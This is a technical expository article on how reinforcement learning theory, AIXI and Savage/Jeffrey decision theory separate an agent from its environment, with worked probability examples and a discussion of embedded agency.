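# The boundary between agent and environment in reinforcement learning and universal agents

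## The agent, its environment and the channel between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Its theory divides every problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. A boundary separates the two, and they affect each other only through a channel that carries actions to the environment and information back to the agent. This division describes a chess program almost literally, but it is a real assumption for a robot or an animal, whose insides belong to the same physical world as its surroundings.

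### The loop

A program that plays the Atari game Pong moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and tries to hit a ball past a second paddle, which the console controls. At each step, the program sends an action (up, down or stay), and the game returns a percept, which consists of an observation (the picture on the screen) and a reward (the change in the score). Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that games suit this kind of research because the score already provides a reward.

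The history is the sequence of actions and percepts exchanged so far. The policy, the rule by which the program picks its next action, is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible action. The environment is a function that takes a history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible percept. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define the interface as the two sets that agent and environment must share: the possible actions and the possible observations. They require at least two actions, since with only one the agent would have no choice.

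A policy π and an environment ν together fix the probability of every history. If $h_k$ stands for the history before step $k$, $a_k$ for the action at that step and $e_k$ for the percept that follows, the probability of the first $t$ steps is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\,\nu(e_k \mid h_k a_k)$$

Suppose that after some history the Pong program moves up with probability 0.8, and that the game responds to this move with a lost point with probability 0.1. The probability of both is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The first factor comes entirely from the program's policy π, and the second entirely from the game ν. Mathematically, the agent and environment are separate in the sense that either π or ν can be replaced without changing the other.

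Nothing else about the agent enters the theory. Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy, and Leike mostly ignores the difference as well. Two programs that assign the same probabilities after every history are therefore the same agent, even if they run on very different hardware. The policy also includes any learning the agent does. In the history-based formalism, a program that loses for an hour and then starts to win has a single policy throughout, which gives different answers after long histories than after short ones, although in ordinary speech we would say its policy had changed. So when theorists call an agent's policy fixed, the agent may still be able to learn.

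### States, values and hypotheses

Histories grow without limit, so most practical work tries to base decisions on something shorter. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of what happened earlier. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A single frame of Pong does not meet this requirement because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Leike notes that most Atari games are MDPs if one treats the last four frames as a single percept.

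When the agent sees one frame at a time, Pong is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The environment has a complete state that changes by a Markov rule, but the agent receives only percepts that depend on that state. Leike's example of why an agent in the real world needs memory is a shopper in a supermarket, who cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember them. Any environment can be described as a POMDP if the whole history serves as the state, which means allowing infinitely many states.

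The value of a policy in a given environment is the total reward expected from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. The most common scheme multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^{k-1}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full when it arrives on the next step, but counts as about 0.39 when it arrives ten steps ahead. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. With the same $\gamma$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

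Computing a value requires knowing the environment, which a learner does not know. A Bayesian agent instead starts with a hypothesis class, a set of candidate environments. It gives each a prior probability and updates these probabilities as percepts arrive. Suppose the Pong program considers it equally likely that the console's paddle misses one ball in five or one in two. After a single miss, the probability of the first hypothesis drops from 0.5 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, reports that an agent whose prior rules out the true environment is informally said to be in "Bayes Hell". Many of the theory's guarantees hold only if the true environment is in the class, which is a strong reason to make the class large.

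AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, applies that reasoning to a hypothesis class containing every computable environment, meaning every environment whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. It gives more prior weight to environments with shorter programs, discards those that the history contradicts, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over those that remain. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence but acknowledges a significant gap between the theory and current practice. Leike advises reading AIXI as an abstract description of what a very capable learner does, not as a plan for building one. On either reading, AIXI keeps the agent-environment loop unchanged, as a policy on one side of the channel whose uncertainty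 is entirely about the environment on the other side.

### Alexei and Emmy

Researchers call this arrangement dualistic, or Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes a clean separation between agent and environment, with well-defined channels. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI, which Hutter invented, a "Cartesian dualist" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

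*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the best-known picture of the alternative by comparing two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function that takes button presses and returns pictures. He compares the possible inputs and picks the one that leads to the most reward. He can hold every game he might be playing in his mind, in full detail, and only has to find out which one it is. He never has to think about his own brain, because none of the games contains it.

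Emmy lives inside the world that she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is a fact about that world, and she will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the others. She has no function to which she can feed different inputs, as Alexei does. She is also smaller than the world and cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, so she cannot begin the Bayesian procedure in its standard form. And since she is made of the same material as everything around her, she can alter herself, with no assurance that the change will help or that her goals will survive it.

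Emmy is an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of such agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of parts similar to those of the environment. These properties are related. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and an environment much larger than the agent can contain copies of it.

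The contrast between Alexei and Emmy is better read as one between two models than between two kinds of real system, because one system can call for either model. The Pong program is an Alexei with respect to Pong. It is also a process on a computer in a room, where somebody can edit its code or unplug the computer, and to predict what happens then, we must model it as an Emmy. Leike similarly says that dualism is accurate for algorithms that play chess, Go or video games, but often false for agents in the real world, where the environment contains and also computes them. How much this undermines AIXI is disputed. Even Demski and Garrabrant, who use AIXI as a foil, say it explains well how agents like Alexei work, and they want an equally good theory for Emmy.

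### Where the line runs

Dualism requires a boundary between agent and environment but does not specify where it lies. As a general rule, Sutton and Barto place it at the limit of the agent's absolute control, so anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment.

This rule places most of a body in the environment, including a robot's motors, linkages and sensors and a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The reward is also outside the agent, even when a body computes it internally, because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set it at will would have no task left. The rule does not depend on what the agent knows. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Similarly, a Pong program that contained the game's full source code would still have the ball in its environment.

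One of the textbook's examples shows that the boundary can lie inside a robot's body. A mobile robot collects empty drink cans in an office, and its agent decides whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. The agent's only information is whether the battery's charge is high or low. Although the battery is inside the robot, the model treats its charge as the environment's state. If the battery runs flat during a search, the robot shuts down until someone rescues and recharges it. The model records this as an ordinary step from "low" to "high" with a reward of −3, however long the robot was shut down, and the agent then makes its next decision.

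The rule leaves the location of the boundary partly open. Sutton and Barto ask their students where it should lie for someone driving a car. The actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles, or high-level choices about where to go. They leave as an exercise whether one of these is right or the choice is free, but note that in practice, selecting particular states, actions and rewards settles the boundary. This is somewhat circular, because finding out what the agent controls requires a list of its actions, and the designer writes that list with a boundary already in mind. If "absolute control" is taken strictly, even the pedals and muscles fall outside the agent, since pedals can jam and muscles can cramp. The agent then includes only the selection of actions, which is all that the formal definition of a policy contains.

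### Five assumptions

The theory's definitions imply five assumptions. All of them hold for the Pong program as long as it plays on a simulated console that pauses between moves and nobody interferes with the computer.

1. The interface is fixed. The sets of possible actions and percepts never change, and nothing crosses the boundary except their members. Aslanides points out that every action is also available in every situation, so the designer of an environment has to specify what happens even after an illegal move. The game reaches the program through the picture and the score, and the heat of the console has no effect on it.

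2. Agent and environment take turns. Aslanides likens the loop to a two-player game in which each side moves only after the other has finished. Leike grants that discrete steps may seem unnatural for a robot in a continuous world, and replies that its electronics work at discrete frequencies anyway. That is a fair answer about the steps. It does not help with a ball that keeps moving while the program is still working out where to put the paddle.

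3. Computation costs nothing. A function has no running time, uses no energy and fills no memory. Leike sets computing limits aside deliberately, to isolate the difficulties that would survive without them. With unlimited computing power, a program could solve chess by searching every line of play to the end, but an agent in an unknown environment would still have to learn what that environment is like.

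4. Nothing in the world can alter the policy. Percepts are inputs to the function: they affect which action comes out and leave the function as it was. Wyeth and Hutter have this in mind when they call AIXI a dualist, since its actions adapt to what it perceives but no event in the environment can overwrite the policy itself. Alexei, likewise, can treat himself as an atom that has no parts and never changes.

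5. There is one agent, attached to one channel. The formula for the probability of a history has room for a single series of actions, and everything else that makes decisions, including whatever moves the opposing paddle, is part of ν. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a copy of the agent elsewhere in the environment destroys any well-defined channel. The same computation would then affect the world in two places, and the model would count only one of those effects as the agent's action.

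## What AIXI assumes about its channel, and what theory gains

All five assumptions have counterparts in the mathematics of AIXI, and the theory's main results depend on them.

### Two machines and two tapes

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on a second shared tape for the agent to read. Each machine also does its own calculations on a private work tape that the other cannot access.

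This drawing already contains much of the dualism. The interface consists of the symbols that may appear on the shared tapes. Because the work tapes are private, no percept can overwrite the agent's program. The machines take turns because each can read a symbol only after the other has written it. The agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept before the next step begins. Each machine waits for as long as the other takes to calculate.

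If the environment is known and deterministic, we can find the best policy by trying all of them. With two possible actions, two possible percepts and a lifetime of three steps, the agent faces one decision at the first step, two at the second (one for each percept it may have received) and four at the third. Seven decisions with two options each make 2⁷ = 128 policies. Hutter considers this problem trivial because the environment is completely known. But the search works only if the environment stays the same when we exchange one policy for another, and the full theory keeps this assumption.

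### Percepts given actions

When the environment is uncertain, probabilities take the place of a single exchange. Let $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$ be the probability that environment ν returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent's actions are $a_1$ to $a_t$. It is the product of the environment's factors in the formula for the probability of a history, with the policy's factors left out:

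$$\nu(e_1 \mid a_1)\times\nu(e_2 \mid h_2 a_2)\times\cdots\times\nu(e_t \mid h_t a_t)$$

The double bar separates percepts, which have probabilities, from actions, which are inputs. For example, Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use an environment with no observations, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Reward 0 has probability 1 after action 0, and reward 1 has probability 1 after action 1. The other two combinations of action and reward have probability 0. The four probabilities add up to 2 because they form two distributions, one for each action, rather than a single distribution over what will happen. Neither gives the probability that the agent will choose 1.

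Hutter named such functions chronological conditional semimeasures. Leike replaces "conditional" with "contextual", because a conditional probability normally comes from a joint distribution over actions and percepts, and an environment has no such distribution. AIXI is dualistic in the precise sense that its hypotheses assign no probability to the agent's actions.

The assumption about turns is that the environment is "chronological". If two sequences of actions agree up to step $t$, the environment must give the same probabilities to all percepts up to step $t$. The environment may still contain a good predictor that uses the full history to guess the agent's next action, but the guess cannot depend on an action the agent has yet to take.

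In a semimeasure, unlike an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than one. Some programs loop forever and never print their next percept, and the missing probability is the chance that the exchange ends there. No general method can identify these programs beforehand, so a theory that lists all programs has to include them. AIXI's hypothesis class consists of the chronological semimeasures that are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate their probabilities with estimates that never fall, though there may be no way to tell how far the estimates still are from the true values. The class includes every computable environment and some that are not quite computable.

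Leike defends the restriction to computable environments on physical grounds. He sees no evidence that the real universe is incomputable, because quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories and a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

### The universal mixture

AIXI combines all these hypotheses into a single weighted average, the universal mixture ξ:

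$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces this method to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who would have picked the simplest.

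Up to a constant factor, we get the same mixture by summing over programs directly. Let $U$ be a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program $p$, and let $\ell(p)$ be the program's length in bits:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) \approx \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t}) = e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

In this version, learning is elimination. We feed the agent's past actions to every program and keep those that print exactly the percepts that the agent received. A random environment corresponds to a great many programs, each with different coin flips written into it. The running time of a program appears nowhere in the formula, so a short program that needs a billion years for each percept weighs as much as an equally short one that answers at once. The assumption that computation costs nothing therefore applies to the agent's hypotheses as well as to the agent. (Leike also discusses a "speed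 prior", which divides each program's weight by its running time.)

When a new percept arrives, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{t+1}) = w(\nu \mid h_t)\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_t a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_t a_t)}$$

Both the numerator and the denominator condition on the action $a_t$. The update therefore depends on how well each hypothesis predicted the percept after that action, and not on how well it predicted the action.

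### Echo and inverse

An agent has two hypotheses, each with a prior of ½. Echo returns the agent's action as the reward, and inverse returns the opposite, 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. The agent chooses 1. This choice doesn't change the weights, so until the reward arrives, the mixture gives a reward of 1 the probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If the reward is 1, the weight of echo becomes (½ × 1) / ½ = 1 and that of inverse drops to 0. If the reward is 0, the weight of inverse becomes 1 and that of echo drops to 0.

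This would change if the hypotheses also predicted the agent's behaviour, as they do in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, where each hypothesis describes an agent and its surroundings together. The agent's own choice would then count as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis pairs echo with an agent that picks 1 nine times out of ten, and the other pairs inverse with an agent that picks 1 three times out of ten. If the agent picks 1, the weight of echo rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 before any reward arrives. If it picks 0, the weight of echo falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125.

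The difference affects what the agent should do. If only one step remains, the expected reward is 0.75 for picking 1 and 0.875 for picking 0 (the probability of inverse after that choice), so an agent that reasons this way prefers 0. Under AIXI's kind of reasoning, both actions have an expected reward of ½. Both calculations use the same two environments, so the preference comes entirely from the agent's beliefs about itself, which a dualistic agent doesn't have.

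### Choosing and averaging in turn

With the mixture in place, AIXI's choice at step $t$ of a lifetime of $m$ steps is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m} \parallel a_{1:m})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward contained in percept $e_t$. If we replace ξ by the sum over programs, the whole definition consists of one line with a universal Turing machine in it, although Hutter warns that nobody should expect to grasp its full meaning from that line.

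The formula is easiest to read from the right. For every possible future, it multiplies the total reward by the probability of the percepts given the actions. Then, working backwards through the steps, it sums over the percepts, because the agent does not control them, and maximizes over the actions, because the agent chooses them. The sums and maximums alternate because the agent chooses its action at step $t+1$ after seeing the percept of step $t$.

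Echo and inverse show how much expected reward the order of maximum and sum adds. Over two steps, an agent that had to commit to both actions in advance would expect a total reward of 1. Choosing 1 twice, for example, earns 2 in echo and nothing in inverse, while choosing 1 and then 0 earns 1 in either. An agent that follows the formula uses its first action to find out which environment it is in, at an expected reward of ½, and then earns a certain 1 at the second step, for a total of 1.5. If it had known the environment from the start, it would have earned 2. The alternation of maximum and sum produces this exploration without a separate rule, at least when exploring sacrifices little reward.

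The formula also takes a maximum at each later step, which assumes that the same agent, with its policy intact, will be there to choose. If somebody edits the agent's code tomorrow, something else may choose tomorrow's action, but the formula still contains a maximum for it. Leike states that as long as the agent's discounting is consistent over time, reaching a given history does not change what it had planned to do there. This assumes that nothing alters the agent between planning and acting.

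The formula also contains only one series of maxima, over AIXI's own actions. The choices of all other agents fall under the sums, as part of the mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the general construction, in which inserting the policies of all but one agent into a multi-agent world produces an ordinary single-agent environment for the remaining agent. The others may also be maximising something, but AIXI treats this only as a regularity in its percepts. A second copy of AIXI's own decision procedure would also have to go under the sums, as if its choices were unrelated to those under the maxima.

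### What the separation buys

AIXI's hypotheses are functions of the agent's actions, so they define a consequence for every action, including those the agent will never take. If a model instead assigns probabilities to the agent's actions, the consequence of an action is a conditional probability, and computing it means dividing by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it will not choose an action, that probability is zero and the consequence is undefined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore needs a condition that AIXI does not, a "grain of uncertainty", under which the agent's model never rules out any history or action completely.

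A best policy also exists under Leike's conditions, which are finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards, and discount weights with a finite sum. If the set of actions were infinite, there might be no best action. For example, if action number $n$ gives a reward of 1 − 1/$n$ and there is no last action, every action has a better one after it. The fixed interface excludes such cases. Leike also proves a bound that lets the agent limit how far ahead it plans. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan that looks 44 steps ahead misses at most one per cent of the maximum possible total discounted reward.

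Theorists can also study policies and environments separately. Leike shows that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. Always choosing 1 earns 2 in echo and 0 in inverse over two steps, so it earns 1 on average in the mixture. For the best policies, the average is only an upper bound. The most an agent can expect to earn in the mixture is at most the weighted average of what it could earn if it knew which environment it was in. In the example, these figures are 1.5 and 2, so the agent loses half a point on average by not knowing its environment.

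The same freedom lets researchers redesign one side without changing the other. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent whose hypotheses are about future returns, whereas AIXI's are about percepts. This freedom also lets researchers rank agents. The Legg-Hutter score, which *From AGI to ASI* presents as a formal measure of intelligence, places the same policy in every computable environment and averages its rewards, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

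The gain that matters most for learning is dominance. Let μ be the true environment and suppose that it is in the hypothesis class. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is μ with its weight, so for any percepts and any actions

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\,\mu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

If the true environment μ has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture never gives a series of percepts less than 1/1,024 of its true probability, however long the series is. Measured in bits, the mixture's total loss can therefore exceed that of a predictor who knows μ by at most log₂(1/$w(\mu)$), which is ten bits for this weight. This limit covers the entire future, and an agent that kept predicting badly would soon exceed it. In the example with echo and inverse, the limit is one bit, and the agent incurs all of that loss on the first reward.

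Dominance implies that, with probability one, the mixture's predictions about the whole remaining future converge to the true probabilities. This is a classic theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restates for agents. The environment does not have to be Markov or settle into a stable pattern. Leike extends the result to values, showing that whatever policy the agent follows, its estimate of how well that policy will do converges to the truth.

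The words "whatever policy" depend on the double bar. Dominance holds for every sequence of actions, however the agent chose them, because the mixture never had to predict the actions. A variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts loses this guarantee, and some sequences of actions prevent its predictor from learning even echo. Wyeth and Hutter conclude in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that such difficulties justify Hutter's choice of a separate mixture for environments.

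### How far the guarantees reach

Convergence guarantees accurate predictions only for the policy the agent follows, not for the alternatives. Suppose action 0 always gives a reward of 0.6, while action 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step in one possible world and permanently ends all rewards in the other. If the agent gives each world a weight of ½, it expects an average of 0.5 per step from switching to action 1, so it stays with action 0. It never switches, because nothing it observes after action 0 is evidence about which world it is in. It predicts its own rewards perfectly, but if it is in the first world, it forgoes 0.4 at every step.

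The choice of $U$, which decides what counts as a short program, has a similar effect. Hutter's original paper of 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, observes that the mixture depends slightly on this choice and that all universal mixtures agree up to a constant factor, since they dominate each other. This is largely reassuring for prediction, because enough data makes up for any constant. But when an agent acts, a weight that is wrong at the start can keep it from ever collecting the data that would correct that weight, as the example with the two worlds shows. Leike proves that unlucky or malicious choices of $U$ make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concludes that the Legg-Hutter score is entirely subjective.

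Hutter had also shown a weaker result, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike finds that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not set AIXI apart. None of this is an argument against dualism itself. Leike's preferred remedy is an agent that occasionally draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts as if it were the true one. The channel still separates this agent from its environment, and the agent does approach optimal behaviour.

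### An agent outside its own hypotheses

No program can compute AIXI. A program can approximate the mixture ξ from below, so ξ is itself a member of the hypothesis class. Maximizing over actions is the obstacle, because the agent must know which of two actions has the greater value and has only estimates whose errors it cannot bound. If the values are close, the estimates may switch order repeatedly. If they are equal, no finite calculation will confirm the tie.

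Leike shows that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can make successive guesses at AIXI's action that always eventually settle on the right one. Leike also proves that approximations of AIXI that accept any action within a small margin of the best are limit computable. This is still a modest result, since nobody can tell when the guesses have settled. Hutter's AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, is computable outright but takes an enormous amount of time to run.

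Every environment in the class is lower semicomputable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains a working AIXI. Some contain computable imitations, but AIXI cannot assign any probability to the hypothesis that a machine in its world is carrying out exactly its own calculation. This does no harm when AIXI is a lone agent connected to its environment by a channel. The convergence theorem requires the environment to be in the class but does not restrict how the actions are chosen, so an AIXI that is separate from its environment can learn about it despite being incomputable itself.

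This protection fails when the environment contains a second AIXI. No hypothesis in the class can describe that agent, so dominance fails and the theorem no longer applies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing agent to the class does not help when two players model each other. If the first player's hypotheses expand to include the second player's policy, the first player's best policy may change, and then the second player's hypotheses are out of date. A solution requires a class that already contains the agents who reason with it. Reflective oracles, a device from mathematical logic, provide such a class.

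### Agent and environment can change places

Agents and environments are defined in the same form, as functions from what has happened so far to probabilities for the next symbol. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, point out that exchanging the sets of actions and observations therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. Echo, for instance, becomes an agent that repeats whatever it observed last. Their example is a game of poker between Alice and Bob, in which each player's actions are the other's observations.

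Abel and colleagues measure an agent's empowerment, the influence of its actions on later observations, and its plasticity, the influence of observations on its later actions. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. They also prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If the agent passes the test in a given exchange, the environment does too, so the test cannot tell them apart.

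Hutter had noticed the symmetry in his picture of the two machines and wrote that reward removes it "somewhat". Part of each percept is a number that the agent must try to increase, while no part of an action has this role for the environment. He included this asymmetry because humans would eventually be the environment of such a machine, and they would want to tell it what is good and bad without taking instructions in return. He added that the environment may still read a reward into the agent's actions and learn from it, but doesn't have to.

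The asymmetry in AIXI's equation is that it takes maxima over one set of symbols and sums over the other. The probabilities do not determine which set gets the maxima. In the poker game, we can write the equation with maxima over Alice's bets and sums over Bob's, or write it for Bob and treat Alice as part of his environment.

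## The same separation in decision theory, game theory and control theory

Statisticians, economists and engineers were separating decision-makers from their environments decades before Hutter introduced AIXI. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the classic version in decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty.

### States, acts and consequences

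Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and an unbroken sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg's condition is the state of the world, which the cook doesn't know. A consequence is anything that may happen to the cook, such as eating a six-egg omelet or having a saucer to wash. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl is the function that assigns a six-egg omelet to "good" and five ruined eggs to "rotten". If two acts have the same consequences in every state, Savage counts them as one act, much as Abel and colleagues count two programs with the same policy as one agent.

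To find the expected utility of an act $a$, we multiply the utility $u$ of its consequence in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a(s))$$

The act appears only in the second factor, so the probability of a state is the same whatever the chooser does. In AIXI's mixture, by contrast, the probabilities of percepts depend on the agent's actions. In both cases, the agent's own acts have no probabilities.

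This separation let Savage derive probabilities from choices. If someone can bet on either rain or snow tomorrow for the same prize and picks rain, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. That inference would fail if her bet could change the weather. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, exactly one assignment of probabilities to states fits them.

### The student's mistake

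The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort. If she is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. She concludes that it is better not to study. Some illustrative utilities make her reasoning explicit:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't study | 10 | 2 |
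| Studies | 8 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 2 in both columns, so it dominates studying. Savage's formula also ranks not studying higher for every probability $p$ of passing, because studying is worth $8p$ and not studying is worth $8p + 2$.

The mistake is to use the same $p$ in both rows. Suppose her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6.

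According to Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Savage recognised this limitation and required that states be independent of acts. In the lecture notes *Lecture 3*, Briggs (2014) imagines Savage replying to the student, "You've picked the states wrong!" Whether she passes depends partly on what she does, so it can't be a state.

Savage's treatment of the eggs suggests how to pick better ones. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage splits each of the two states according to the answer, which makes four. The student can likewise split her states according to what would happen after each act:

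| | Passes either way | Passes only if she studies | Passes only if she doesn't | Fails either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't study | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Studies | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |

The probabilities assume that studying never causes her to fail. Not studying no longer dominates, because in the most likely state studying has a utility of 8 and not studying has a utility of 2. The expected utilities are again 7.2 for studying and 3.6 for not studying.

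Each new state is a function from acts to results, so it is a small environment in the reinforcement learning sense. The state where she passes only if she studies resembles echo, and the state where she passes only if she doesn't resembles inverse. A reinforcement learner can't make the student's mistake in this form, because each of its hypotheses specifies what would follow every action.

However, the repair makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of acts. With two possible results, two acts produce four states, but ten acts produce 1,024. Savage's theory also provides no test of whether the repair has made the states independent of the acts. Briggs notes that Savage's framework has no good way to express independence in terms of probability. Doing so would require comparing the probability of a state given one act with its probability given another, and Savage's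 acts have no probabilities. The modeller must therefore decide what the student can influence before applying the theory, just as the designer of a reinforcement learner must first list the actions.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post, also objects that Savage requires a person to have preferences among all functions from states to consequences, including ones she considers impossible. The student's table has four states and four consequences, which make 4⁴ = 256 functions, and she can perform only two of them. One of the others is "pass without studying in every state", even though in one state she fails whatever she does. We can't simply delete such functions, because Savage defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between acts that produce them in every state.

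### Small worlds

Savage's person makes only one decision in her life. If one choice leads to another, Savage treats them as one choice between complete plans, such as "break the egg into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast". This is the same step as moving from actions to policies. Taken to the limit, it means comparing every possible plan for the rest of one's life in every possible state of the world, a demand Savage calls "utterly ridiculous". He thinks people can't do this even for a picnic or a game of chess. His ideal person also cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematics, so she could name the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. AIXI's formula is an overall plan of this kind and assumes the same unlimited calculation.

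In practice, people analyse what Savage calls a small world, which leaves out most distinctions between states. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. If we care only about the one brown egg among them, two states are enough, each representing 2,048 states of the dozen.

Whether something counts as an act or a consequence also depends on how much of the world the modeller includes. Savage imagines a man called Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. In Jones's small world, owning the convertible is a definite consequence. In the larger world, its value depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm and whether illness in the family leaves him short of money, so owning it is an act with a different consequence in each state.

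Savage worked out when this simplification is safe and showed that it can give the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny and a rainy summer equally likely. To him, winning a convertible is worth 3 more than winning nothing if the summer is sunny, and 1 more if it is rainy. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is sunny is then worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is rainy is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. An observer who treats the car as a prize of fixed value will infer from Jones's choices that he gives a sunny summer a probability of 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. In Savage's own example, every choice within the small world is consistent with the wrong probabilities. He calls such a world a pseudo-microcosm, and calls a small world a microcosm only if its probabilities agree with those of the large world. He could not give general criteria for choosing a good small world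 and thought there might be none beyond judgement and experience.

### Acts that have probabilities

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement of independence in *The Logic of Decision*, a book of 1965. He treats "the student studies" and "the student passes" as propositions of the same kind, each with its own probability. To evaluate an act $A$, he weights each state $S$ by its probability given the act:

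$$EU(A) = \sum_{S} P(S \mid A)\,u(A \text{ and } S)$$

With this formula, the student's original table gives the right answer. If acts and states are independent, $P(S \mid A)$ equals $P(S)$, so Jeffrey's theory recommends the same acts as Savage's.

In Jeffrey's example, a country is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons and expects its rival to make the same choice. In the *Decision Theory* version, war has a utility of −100 if both countries arm and −50 if neither does, while peace has a utility of 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming is better by 50 whether or not there is a war. But someone who believes in deterrence may put the probability of war at 0.1 after arming and 0.8 after disarming. Arming is then worth −10 and disarming −30. A critic of deterrence who puts the probability at 0.1 in both cases also gets −10 for arming, but 40 for disarming. The two disagree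 about whether war depends on the choice, and the dominance argument for disarming assumes that it does not.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* prefers the version of Jeffrey's framework that the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped develop, because it suits a decision-maker who is part of the world. She can have beliefs about what she will do and leave out whatever she considers impossible. A commenter replies that Savage's framework can also accommodate facts about the chooser, if one stretches the definitions of state, act and consequence. The student's new states, which describe how results depend on her acts, already stretch the definitions in this way, but the acts themselves still have no probabilities.

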